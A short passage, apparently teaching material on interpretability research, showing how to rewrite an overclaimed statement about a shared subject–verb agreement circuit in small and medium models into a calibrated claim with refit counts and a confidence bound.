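The researcher would have good evidence that G works in both sizes. But other circuits also passed, her lists are incomplete, and two sizes trained on one dataset don't establish a general pattern across scale. So she should replace the first sentence below with the second.

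| Weak version | Corrected version |
|---|---|
| "Small and medium models use the same circuit for subject–verb agreement, which shows that the mechanism is universal across scale." | "One circuit description for subject–verb agreement passed our resampling test in all ten refits of a 6-layer model and all ten refits of a 12-layer model trained on the same text. Other circuits also passed, and at either size up to 26% of training runs could lack this one (95% confidence)." |
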